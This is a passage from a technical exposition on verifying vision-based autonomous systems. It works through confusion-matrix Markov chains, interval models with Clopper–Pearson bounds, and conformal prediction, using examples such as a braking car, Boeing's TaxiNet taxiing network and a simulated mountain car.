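| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Write C(y, x) for the probability that the classifier reports y when the true class is x. The car's dynamics and controller are deterministic, so the reports are the only source of chance, and

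> P(car moves from state s to state s′) = sum of C(y, x), over all reports y that make the controller move the car from s to s′.

When a fast car approaches a pedestrian, for example, the reports "pedestrian" and "other object" both make it slow down, so it slows with probability 10/15 + 2/15 = 0.8. Repeating this calculation for every state gives a Markov chain, and Badithela and colleagues prove that the chain satisfies a formula with the same probability as the car does.

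The result depends heavily on the car's speed. A car that starts at speed 10 needs 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 cells to stop, which is exactly the distance it has. The first nine reports must therefore be "pedestrian" or "other object", and the tenth must be "pedestrian". This happens with probability 0.8^9 × 10/15, or 0.0895. (The paper misplaces the decimal point and prints 0.895.) A car with a maximum speed of 1 can stop in one step, so only the last report matters, and the car stops with probability 0.67.

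Designers of safety-critical systems usually try to maximise recall, the share of real pedestrians that the classifier reports. This tends to lower precision, the share of "pedestrian" reports that are correct. In Badithela and colleagues' results, higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop when there was none, which violates another part of the specification. Maximising recall is therefore not always the best way to satisfy the whole specification.

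The trade-off is easy to calculate for the slow car. Under their method for building a matrix from precision and recall, a classifier with recall 0.9 and precision 0.6 stops the car for 90% of pedestrians and 30% of other objects and empty pavements. A classifier with recall 0.6 and precision 0.9 stops it for 60% and about 3%, respectively. If one run in ten involves a pedestrian, the first classifier satisfies the specification in 72% of runs and the second in 93%.

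Few people would choose the second classifier, because with it the vehicle fails to stop for four pedestrians in ten. Under the specification, a needless stop and a failure to stop for a person are equally bad, so a single satisfaction probability does not distinguish between them. Setting a separate limit for each true class is safer, and the method allows this because it computes a probability for each class.

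### Replacing the camera and the network

*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to TaxiNet, a real perception network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. On average, its estimates are off by 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees.

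The controller in the model divides the 16-metre width of the taxiway into five bands of 3.2 metres each, and the heading into "left", "straight" and "right", with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees on either side. This makes 15 combinations of position and heading. The model also has failure states for an aircraft that has left the taxiway or turned too far.

The same position can produce many different images, depending on the light, the weather and the state of the camera. Nobody has a usable mathematical model of all this, and the network itself is too large for most formal methods. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replace the camera and the network with a single random map from the true state to the reported state:

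> P(network outputs s′ when the true state is s) = (number of images of s that the network classifies as s′) / (total number of images of s).

They estimated these probabilities from 11,108 images supplied by Boeing. For the heading, the counts and the resulting probabilities were:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
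| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

The network recognises a left heading almost every time but a right heading only about half the time, which Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest may be due to the position of the camera. It also mistakes a straight heading for a left one in 30% of images. (*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses the same heading probabilities but asks what the network would have to do for the aircraft to be safe.)

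The size of the random map depends on the number of categories, not parameters in the network, so the same analysis would work for a much larger network. The analysis requires only the network's outputs on test images, which developers usually have already. To keep the chain small, Păsăreanu and colleagues use one matrix for position and another for heading, and treat the two errors as independent.

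### The probability of leaving the taxiway

Boeing's engineers specified two properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, and its heading must never be more than 35 degrees off, because recovering from such an angle would be hard. For each property, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that an aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, violates it within a time limit N. The limit can be short because a separate planner sets waypoints along the route, and the system only has to steer from one to the next.

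Păsăreanu and colleagues also analysed a version with a run-time check on the network. They extracted rules from the network's internal activity to predict large errors (more than 1 metre or 5 degrees). Each rule is a list of conditions on neuron values, such as "neuron 85 in the first dense layer is at most −0.998". If an image meets every condition in a rule, the check fails and the camera takes another image. After M failures in a row, the system hands control to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot.

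Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the check, or 82.1%. The network was more accurate on these, so Păsăreanu and colleagues built new confusion matrices from them alone. The extended version of the paper, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), includes the code for both chains. Working through it by hand for N = 4, which allows three control steps, gives these approximate probabilities:

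| Failure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8 metres from the centre line | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Heading more than 35 degrees off | 0.017 | 0.008 |

The check roughly halves both risks, but they remain high for such a short stretch. If a route had 20 stretches like this and the aircraft started each one centred and straight, its chance of leaving the taxiway at some point would be about 17% without the check and 8% with it. TaxiNet was at an early stage, and Păsăreanu and colleagues report that Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities. Boeing is retraining the network in response to the confusion matrices.

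### How much the images can establish

The 0.516 for a right heading comes from 1,972 images, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.54. An error in one entry affects every path through the chain that uses it. To account for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a model checker that takes the image counts instead of fixed probabilities and computes a confidence interval for the probability that the whole property holds.

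At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals stayed below about 0.04 for leaving the taxiway and 0.06 for turning too far, and the run-time check made them narrower. Calculating these intervals is much slower than an ordinary calculation. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for the first property with the check and N = 30, but FACT could not get beyond N = 4 in two hours.

The FACT analysis also leaves out any error that never occurred in the data. The network never classified a left heading as a right one, so the chain assigns this mistake a probability of zero. But zero cases in 2,101 images are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. An error this rare may hardly matter over three steps, but it could matter if the requirement were one failure in a million.

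Widening the interval does not correct for unrepresentative images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that these conditions stay the same over time. They call their analysis "average-case" and leave relaxing these assumptions to future work. If many of the 11,108 images were neighbouring frames from the same few taxi runs, they would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent samples, and the intervals would be too narrow.

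### When the same error keeps coming back

The chain draws the error at each step independently. But an aircraft that taxis at dawn receives one dim image after another, so its errors are likely to be correlated.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, found several lasting causes of error in an earlier version of TaxiNet. They ran the whole system on a runway in a flight simulator for 30 seconds at a time, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first ten seconds and then stay there. It did so in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate, every run succeeded, so the network was responsible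 for all the failures.

These percentages are not comparable with the probabilities from the Markov chain, because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres to the side and 30 degrees off course. The causes are more informative. The network consistently did badly in the early morning. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image and caused errors, which disappeared when Fremont and colleagues switched off shadows in the simulator. The aircraft veered off completely about 1,450 metres along the runway, at an intersection where another runway hid the markings. A tyre mark on the runway had a negligible effect.

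Retraining on a wider range of images removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, and in the best version only 0.6% of runs left the runway. The intersection remained a problem until Fremont and colleagues used training sets with extra images of it.

As with the underwater vehicle's monitors, assuming independent errors understates the risk of failures that require several wrong readings in a row and overstates the risk of those that require only one. Light is a good test case because *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network's heading was right for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. It was right for 70% of all the images, which implies that about 43% were bright. The next table uses these figures for three consecutive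 readings and treats all wrong readings alike.

| How the errors are related | All three readings wrong | At least one reading wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New light and a new error at each step | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Same light throughout, but a new error at each step | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| All three readings right or all three wrong | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An aircraft on the centre line usually leaves the taxiway only after several wrong readings, because it has to cross more than one band and a correct reading on the way lets the controller steer back. The failure probabilities from the TaxiNet chain are therefore probably too low over a short stretch. Badithela and colleagues' fast car needs ten good reports in succession to stop, so its calculated risk is probably too high. If the classifier gave the same answer throughout the approach, the car would stop with probability 0.67 instead of 0.0895.

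Driving simulations support the concern about long runs of errors. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) simulates an automated car following another vehicle to a red light while its perception system intermittently fails to detect that vehicle. A two-state Markov chain generates the gaps in detection, so the overall share of missed detections and the average length of a gap can be set separately. The length of the gaps affected collisions much more than the share of missed detections did. Two perception systems with the same confusion matrix can therefore carry very different risks.

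*The missing link* (2021), a paper on perception in automated driving, argues that a safety case must address this mismatch explicitly. A hazard often depends on a sequence of errors, but developers measure a classifier one frame at a time. For example, a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle may misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn across its path. The paper proposes a "linking expression", which can vary with conditions, to bound the probability of the harmful sequence using single-frame error rates. In the TaxiNet analysis, the Markov chain provides this link and assumes that errors in different frames are independent.

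Persistence also undermines the run-time check. The chain gives every image a 17.9% chance of failing, regardless of the aircraft's position or whether the previous image failed. The probability of three failures in a row is then 0.179³, or about 0.6%, and Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the system would rarely have to abort. But in their chain the aircraft does not move while the camera tries again, so the next image would show the same scene in the same light. If it always failed for the same reason, the system would hand over to the pilot whenever the first image failed, which is 17.9% of the time. Handing over would not in itself take the aircraft off the taxiway, but a system that keeps stopping for the pilot is much less useful than the calculation suggests.

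### Separate matrices for bright and dark

Watson and colleagues account for lasting changes in the light by using a separate confusion matrix for each lighting condition. For images of an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight, the network gave the right answer 964 times in bright light and mistook the heading for left 44 times. In the dark, it was right 499 times and made this mistake 621 times. A single matrix would average the two conditions, even though this mistake is rare in bright light and is the network's most common answer in the dark.

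A scenario in this method is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20. For each scenario, the model checker computes a summary with two parts. The vector b gives the probability of failing during the scenario from each starting state, and the matrix A gives the probability of surviving it and ending in each possible state. Two scenarios in sequence have the summary

> A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

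In the second equation, the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. Watson and colleagues give an example with two states. From the first state, a scenario leads to failure with probability 0.2, back to the first state with probability 0.6 and to the second state with probability 0.2. From the second state, the probability of failure is 0.1. Starting in the first state, the risk over two scenarios is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

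Once the summaries exist, combining them takes very little time. The table below gives the probability of failure over two scenarios, or 40 steps. In the first column of results, the aircraft starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9. In the second, it starts near the centre with that probability, and its heading can be anything within the limits. Each figure assumes the worst starting distribution that meets its column's condition.

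| Light | Centred and straight | Near the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| Chosen anew at every step | 0.307 | 0.462 |

The last row shows the result of the single-matrix method, which mixes the bright and dark images in the proportions of the original data. Its estimate of 0.307 is ten times the risk in bright light and just over half the risk in the dark. An operator who relied on it would not learn that the system is far safer in bright light, or that it should not run in the dark.

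The figure is reasonable, however, as an average over both kinds of light. If 43% of runs were bright throughout and the rest were dark throughout, the table implies an overall risk of at most 0.43 × 0.030 + 0.57 × 0.551, or about 0.33. For the looser starting condition, the same calculation gives 0.44, slightly below the single-matrix figure. The doubling in the three-reading example does not occur here because failure in the dark is already so likely over 40 steps that further errors add little. The independence assumption distorts the estimate more over short stretches and when failures are rare, which are also the conditions one would want in a safety case.

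Often nobody knows in advance how the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition on the aircraft's starting distribution that has two properties. It must keep the risk in any single scenario below some limit ε, and an aircraft that survives the scenario must satisfy it again at the end. An automated solver checks both. If they hold, then for k scenarios in any order

> P(failure) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

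In bright light alone they proved this with ε = 0.01, so the risk over ten scenarios is at most 9.6%. When any scenario may be bright or dark, ε is 0.306 and the bound reaches 84% after five scenarios. The bound is not tight, but it holds for any order of light and dark, so it needs no assumption about how long either lasts. Watson and colleagues warn that the model is coarse and that readers should take the exact probabilities "with a grain of salt".

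Within each scenario, the chain still draws a new error at every step. Bright images include some with a shadow across the taxiway and some without, and an aircraft with a shadow in view will keep seeing it. Engineers could divide the images further, by shadow or by distance from an intersection, but each division leaves fewer images for estimating each matrix, so its entries are less certain. Engineers would also have to know which conditions matter, and Fremont and colleagues discovered the problems with the shadow and the intersection only by running the whole system thousands of times.

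A condition missing from the data has no confusion matrix. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single probabilities with conservative intervals, and uses data from a new environment to estimate the chance that the old intervals still cover that environment.

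## An automatic braking system: when the error rates are themselves uncertain

A model checker treats every probability in a Markov chain as exact, but error rates estimated from a limited number of images are uncertain, as the TaxiNet counts showed. The single number the checker computes can therefore be too optimistic even when the images are perfectly representative.

The FACT analysis of the taxiing aircraft handled this by putting a confidence interval around the final probability, but it was too slow for more than a few steps. A faster option is to put an interval around each error rate and have the model checker compute the worst case. This turns the chain into an interval Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals.

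In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) build such a model for a car that has to brake for an obstacle in the driving simulator CARLA. The car finds the obstacle with YOLO11, a neural network that detects objects in camera images.

### A car that brakes only for what it detects

The braking system comes from earlier work with an older detector, YOLOv3. As Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, describe it, the controller computes two quantities from the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed:

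> time to collision = distance / speed
>
> warning index = (distance − braking distance) / (speed × 2 seconds)

The two seconds stand for a human driver's reaction time. At 20 metres per second and 60 metres from the obstacle, the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the car can slow by 8 metres per second every second, its braking distance is 25 metres and the warning index is 35/40, or about 0.9. The controller brakes lightly when either the time to collision or the warning index falls to its threshold, and fully when both do.

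If the detector does not report the obstacle, the car does not brake, however close it is. The equations of motion and the controller are known, so the engineers only have to estimate how likely the detector is to report the obstacle from each position.

### From images to intervals

Cleaveland and colleagues group the car's states into bins because no data set has enough images for every exact distance. For each bin, they count how often YOLO11 detected the obstacle and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. Its lower end is the lowest detection probability at which a count at least as high as the observed one is still plausible, and its upper end is the highest at which a count at least as low is still plausible. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* also uses this interval. It is wider than the common alternative, the Wilson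 interval, but its coverage is at least the stated confidence level for any sample size. The Wilson interval's coverage can fall below that level when the true probability is close to 0 or 1, and a good detector's error rates are close to 0.

When the detector never misses, the interval is easy to work out by hand. Take a bin with 200 images and 200 detections, and allow a 0.25% chance of error at each end. The lower end L is the probability for which 200 detections in a row would happen 0.25% of the time:

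> L^200 = 0.0025, so L = 0.0025^(1/200) = 0.970.

The upper end is 1. The data are therefore compatible with a detector that misses the obstacle in up to 3% of images from this bin.

This interval covers the average detection probability over the bin, but the car may be anywhere in the bin. Imagine a bin from 20 to 25 metres in which the detection probability rises from 0.80 at the far edge to 0.96 at the near edge. If the detector succeeds on 90 of 100 images, the 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 0.95, which leaves out the probabilities at both edges. A car that takes its reading at 25 metres is then less safe than the model allows. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore enlarge each interval. They fit a logistic regression, a smooth curve for the detection probability as a function of the state, and use it to estimate how much the probability varies within a bin. In the invented example the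 curve changes by 0.16 across the bin, and moving both ends of the interval outwards by that much (up to a limit of 1) would certainly be enough.

### Dividing the confidence

The more bins a model has, the more likely it is that at least one interval is wrong. If each of 100 intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true value, about five may well be wrong. Cleaveland and colleagues divide the permitted overall error δ equally among the n bins, so each interval may be wrong with probability at most δ/n. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is then at most δ, by the same argument that gave the T × e bound.

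Dividing δ among the bins widens the intervals less than one might expect. The 0.25% in the example above comes from splitting δ = 0.05 equally among ten bins, with half of each share going to each end of the interval. With a single bin, the lower end would have been 0.982 instead of 0.970. With ten bins, shrinking δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 lowers it only from 0.970 to 0.941, because the possible miss rate grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/δ. The more serious drawback of adding bins is that each one gets fewer images.

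The sum is also pessimistic when a state has several possible readings, as in TaxiNet. All the counts for one state come from the same images, so more reports of "left" mean fewer of "straight", and the errors in the two intervals are related. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* notes that a joint confidence region for each state could replace the separate intervals and be tighter.

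### What the model checker does with an interval

At every step, the checker uses the probabilities within the intervals that give the worst result. Suppose the chance of a crash is 0.1 if the detector reports the obstacle now and 0.5 if it doesn't, and the detection probability is between 0.82 and 0.95. The highest crash probability is then 0.82 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.172, and the lowest is 0.12. With a single estimate of 0.9 for the detection probability, it would be 0.14. Repeating the worst-case calculation backwards from the end of the run gives an upper bound on the crash probability for the whole run.

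The theorem of Cleaveland and colleagues then has a simple argument behind it. If every enlarged interval contains the true detection probability at every state in its bin, the real car is one of the cases that the checker considered, so it cannot be more dangerous than the worst of them. The intervals have this property with probability at least 1 − δ. The result is a guarantee in two layers:

> With confidence 1 − δ over the data, the crash probability is at most p.

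The inner probability covers chance events during a drive. The outer one covers the chance that the engineers collected a misleading set of images, so it describes the method rather than the particular car. To get a single figure, we can assume that a misleading data set always leads to a crash, which gives an overall crash probability of at most p + δ. With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.051, nearly all of it from δ. A 95% confidence level therefore makes little sense alongside a very small p, and there is little reason to settle for it because lowering δ takes little extra data.

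The weak point in the theorem is the enlargement, which Cleaveland and colleagues assume is large enough. A fitted curve doesn't prove this. If the detector has a blind spot at 22 metres, say because the obstacle then lines up with a lamp post, a smooth curve will miss it.

### How pessimistic the worst case is

The bound can be very pessimistic because it assumes that the detector is as bad as the data permit in every bin at once. Suppose the car passes through ten bins, takes one reading in each, and crashes if it misses the obstacle even once. If the detector was correct on all 200 images in each bin, each detection probability could still be as low as 0.970, and the crash probability could be as high as 1 − 0.970^10, or 0.26.

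Suppose the same 2,000 images come from 200 complete approaches. None of the approaches contains a miss, so none ends in a crash. A single 95% interval based on whole approaches, with 2.5% error at each end, puts the crash probability at no more than 1.8%. The interval model's bound is 14 times looser on the same images because it doesn't account for how unlikely ten unlucky samples in a row would be.

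In return, engineers can reuse the intervals after changing the brakes or the thresholds, as with the error rates of the underwater vehicle's detector.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic system and then on the braking car. They collected 181,000 data points for the car and also ran the complete system 500 times to check the bounds. The car crashed in 330 of those runs, which puts its crash probability at about 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.70.

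A crash rate this high is useful for catching a model that is too optimistic, since an upper bound below 0.62 would almost certainly be wrong. It is much less useful for judging how loose a bound is, because even the trivial upper bound of 1 is only about 1.5 times the observed rate. The braking results also don't show whether the method could certify a car that crashes once in 10,000 approaches. The ten-bin example suggests that this would take an enormous number of images.

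### Correlated detections

Another problem is that the 2025 model omits the dependence between consecutive readings. The weather and the view change little from one frame to the next, so the 2021 model by Cleaveland and colleagues made the chance of detection depend on recent readings as well as distance.

The checker allows the detection probability to differ at each step, so the bound still holds if a miss lowers that probability from 0.93 to 0.85, as long as both values are inside the interval. The bound fails if misses tend to recur, so that the detection probability after a miss falls below the interval. For example, a detector that misses grey cars in fog may have a detection probability near zero for the rest of the approach, far below the interval's lower end of 0.82, even though its average over all weather is 0.9.

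Neighbouring frames in the data would also make the intervals too narrow, as with the TaxiNet images, and this problem would not show up in a larger data set of the same kind.

### Intervals during a run

Engineers can also use the intervals while the system runs. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* does this with a shield, a program that blocks an action unless it is likely enough to be safe. The shield keeps a range of beliefs about the true state instead of a single belief.

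A two-state example from the paper shows the difference. The shield's belief that the system is in state 1 is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The next reading has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible belief in state 1 is now

> 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. An action that is safe only in state 1 is therefore blocked if the shield requires a probability of 0.6. Taking the middle of each range would give 0.73, and the action would go ahead.

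Each shield ran 200 times on the TaxiNet aircraft, for up to 20 steps per run, at the setting that gave it the fewest failures. The table separates runs that failed from runs in which the aircraft got stuck because the shield blocked every action.

| Shield | Error rates in the simulation | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimates | random within the intervals | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
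| Intervals | random within the intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Single estimates | chosen to cause failures | 37.5% | 14% | 48.5% |
| Intervals | chosen to cause failures | 27% | 34.5% | 38.5% |

The intervals cut failures by about ten percentage points in both cases, though in the second case the aircraft got stuck so often that fewer runs finished. The guarantee has two layers, as it does for the braking car. With the chosen confidence over the data, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, where β is the probability the shield requires and γ is the chance that a permitted action keeps a safe system safe. For TaxiNet γ is 1, but even with β = 0.95, the strictest setting in the experiments, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.95^20, or about 0.36.

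### Verifying a model and then checking that it still fits

Everything so far assumes that the system will run in the environment the data came from. Peper and colleagues build a similar interval model and add a test for whether it fits a different environment.

Peper and colleagues' main example is a simulated vehicle that starts at one corner of a 12-by-12-unit square and must get within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting the barriers along two of the edges. The vehicle has its own exact position but only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. They divide the square into 576 tiles, collect 200 estimates in each, and compute Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability of each possible estimate. At the 95% confidence level, PRISM computes a lower bound on the probability of success of 0.69 from the starting corner and 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5).

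Another set of runs compared the guarantee with simulation. PRISM bounded the probability of success between 0.58 and 1. The vehicle succeeded in every simulated run, which gave a 99% confidence interval from 0.9947 to 1. The model therefore allowed for a failure rate of up to 42% when the real rate was at most about 0.5%. Unlike the braking study, this comparison shows how loose the bound can be when the system works well.

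Much of the looseness comes from the tiles rather than the detector. The model records which tile the vehicle is in but not where in the tile, so one tile can lead to several others, and the checker always assumes the worst of them. All the real trajectories were possible in the model, but only about a fifth of the transitions it allowed ever occurred. Smaller tiles helped dramatically:

| Tile width | Guaranteed probability of success | Time for model checking |
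|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 13.8 s |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 15.4 s |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 15.4 s |

A likely reason for the poor results at the top is that the vehicle moves at most 0.7 units per step. In a tile one unit wide, the worst case may be that it never gets out. (The last row is hard to square with the guarantees of 0.69 to 0.84 above, which also used half-unit tiles and the same confidence level. The settings must have differed in some other way.)

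Finer tiles make larger models, and Peper and colleagues report model size as their main limitation. The 2021 work on the braking car made model checking about ten times faster by assuming that being closer to the obstacle is always more dangerous, which lets the checker ignore transitions to safer tiles. The bound is then proven only if the assumption holds everywhere, and Cleaveland and colleagues point out that it may not, since perception sometimes improves when the car is slightly closer.

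Peper and colleagues' algorithm also leaves a gap in the guarantee, because it splits δ among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. Each tile's intervals are then all correct with probability at least 0.95, but as many as 29 of the 576 tiles could be expected to contain an incorrect interval. Their theorem requires the whole model to be correct with probability 0.95. Dividing δ by the number of tiles as well, as Cleaveland and colleagues do with their bins, would fix this but make the intervals somewhat wider. The algorithm also computes intervals only for estimates that appeared in the data, so it again treats errors that never appeared as impossible.

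### Validation in a new environment

To test the model elsewhere, Peper and colleagues collect new runs and ask how probable it is that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. For each tile they do the following:

1. Start with a uniform prior, in which every combination of error rates is equally likely.
2. Update it with the counts from the new environment. This gives a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1.
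3. Draw many sets of error rates from the updated distribution.
4. Record the share of them that fit inside the old intervals.

This share is the conformance confidence for the tile. If c is the confidence for the whole model, then with probability c, given the new data, the system succeeds in the new environment with at least the probability that PRISM computed for the old one. This requires no new model checking. An ordinary significance test would only show whether the two environments differ detectably, and they could differ without any error rate leaving its interval.

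Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new error rates, but they also require the checker to consider worse cases, so the guaranteed probability of success falls as the conformance confidence rises.

Peper and colleagues tried this on four data sets from the original environment and ten from environments where the waypoint estimates were shifted to one side.

| Environment | Shift | Success rate in simulation | Conformance confidence |
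|---|---|---|---|
| Original (four data sets) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Smallest shift tested | 2.45 | 0.505 | 0.0000 |
| Largest shift tested | 3.00 | 0.025 | 0.0000 |

The separation is perfect, and the eight shifts in between also scored zero. But these cases were easy, because the smallest shift was already larger than the 2 units that counted as reaching the waypoint, and the vehicle failed about half the time. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not be certain whether the guarantee still held there. An engineer would most want to use the test on those smaller shifts, since it is obvious without any statistics that something is wrong when a vehicle misses its goal half the time.

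Scarce data partly explains why the scores for the original environment aren't higher. In Peper and colleagues' example of a simulated mountain car, one tile has 28 readings spread over four of eleven possible estimates. The uniform prior adds one imaginary reading for each of the eleven, so the seven estimates that never occurred still get 18% of the probability on average. Many of the sampled error rates then fall outside the intervals even if nothing has changed.

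### One score for the whole model

Each tile has its own conformance confidence. Peper and colleagues summarise these confidences by their median, because a few tiles with very little data would make the minimum too low. The median separates the environments well, but it can't be used as c in the guarantee, because half the tiles have a confidence no higher than the median and the vehicle may have to cross them.

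Even the minimum, which they call conservative, is too high. The guarantee requires all the tiles to fit at once, and because the method updates each tile separately, the probability of this is the product of their confidences. With a median of 0.78 and only 100 tiles in the data, 50 of them contribute a factor of 0.78 or less, so the product is at most about four in a million. The proven statement therefore provides almost no assurance, even in the environment where the model was built.

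The theorem's condition is stricter than safety requires, because a slightly wrong interval in a tile that the vehicle rarely visits would hardly change its chance of success. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating validation on the states that matter most for the verified property. Using fewer and wider intervals would also raise the product, but would weaken the guarantee from PRISM.

They repeated the study with the mountain car, which has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill and estimates its position from noisy images. Using 1,008 tiles and 100 images per tile, PRISM computed a guaranteed probability of 0.9991 that the car would reach the top within 200 steps from each of two reported states. In both, the car was already most of the way up and moving at or near its top speed, so it needed only a few more steps.

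## A simulated mountain car and a small racing car: conformal bounds on perception error

The interval models in the previous section require a labeller with a finite set of readings, so that engineers can count how often each reading occurs. Many perception systems instead output a number, such as the mountain car's position, and engineers can then bound the size of the error. Robustness scores require such a bound. The delivery robot's score of 0.05 guaranteed an acceptable run if its distance estimates were never off by more than 0.04 metres, but the 0.04 was assumed. Engineers can use conformal prediction to calculate a bound from test runs, along with the probability that the error in a new run will stay within it.

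### Ranking the errors of past runs

Suppose engineers drive a car 19 times, measure its true position with accurate external equipment, and record the largest position error in each run. These 19 numbers are the calibration data. The car then makes a twentieth run without the equipment. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, the largest of the 20 errors is equally likely to come from any of them, so it comes from the new run with probability 1/20. So with probability at least 95%, the new run's error is no larger than the largest calibration error.

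The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 20 results is equally probable. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule for K calibration scores and a permitted failure probability α:

> p = (K + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The bound is the p-th smallest calibration score.

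The new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to K + 1, so it is among the p smallest with probability at least p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 100 runs and α = 0.05, the bound is the 96th smallest error. If p is larger than K, the rule gives no finite bound, so engineers need at least (1 − α)/α runs, which is 19 for α = 0.05.

The rule assumes nothing about the neural network or the distribution of its errors. The bound is large for a bad network, but still valid. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the bound holds with probability at most 1 − α + 1/(K + 1), so it is not much larger than necessary.

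The 95% guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over possible sets of calibration runs as well as over new runs. The bound from a particular set of 19 runs may cover more or less than 95% of future runs. It covers less than 90% if all 19 errors fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has probability 0.9^19, or about 14%. To be 95% sure of covering at least 95% of future runs, engineers can still use the largest error, but they need 59 runs, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. This guarantee has two layers, like the one for the braking car. With 1,000 runs the difference matters less, because the ordinary rule then usually covers between 93.5% and 96.5% of future runs.

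### One score for a whole run

This calculation treats each run as one data point, however many images it contains. The steps within a run are not exchangeable, because the error may grow as the car speeds up and neighbouring images share the same light. Using the largest error in each run as its score avoids this problem, because the errors within a run can then depend on each other in any way. Persistent errors of the kind that distorted the TaxiNet calculation do not invalidate the bound, provided that they are as common in the calibration runs as in new ones.

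The obvious alternative is a separate bound for each step. All T bounds have to hold at once, and by the argument behind the T × e bound, their failure probabilities may add up to at most α. Each step therefore gets α/T. For α = 0.05 and T = 100, the minimum numbers of calibration runs are:

> one bound on the whole run: 0.95 / 0.05 = 19
>
> one bound for each step: 0.9995 / 0.0005 = 1,999.

Separate bounds are also looser than necessary when there is enough data. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues bounded the errors of a network that predicts where pedestrians will walk over the next 20 steps. They used 596 calibration runs and aimed to cover 95% of new runs. The separate bounds covered 99.4% on average, and bounds from a single score per run covered 94.6%.

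A single score gives every step the same bound. Because predictions get worse with time, a bound large enough for the twentieth step is far too large for the first. Dividing each step's error by a typical error for that step before taking the maximum corrects this. The typical errors must come from runs not used for calibration (50 in the pedestrian example), because scores scaled to fit the calibration runs are no longer exchangeable with the score of a new run.

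### From position error to robustness

A bound on the state error leads directly to a bound on the robustness score. Say that a quantity in the specification has Lipschitz constant L if moving the state by d changes the quantity by at most L × d. The STL operators cannot make this error any larger. If every number that goes into a minimum or maximum is off by at most L × d, so is the result, and "not" only changes the sign. If the state error stays below d for a whole run with probability at least 1 − α, then

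> P(true robustness is within L × d of estimated robustness) ≥ 1 − α.

Take a car that must always stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front. The quantity to keep positive is the distance minus two seconds' travel:

| Estimated distance (m) | Estimated speed (m/s) | Distance − 2 × speed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 4 |
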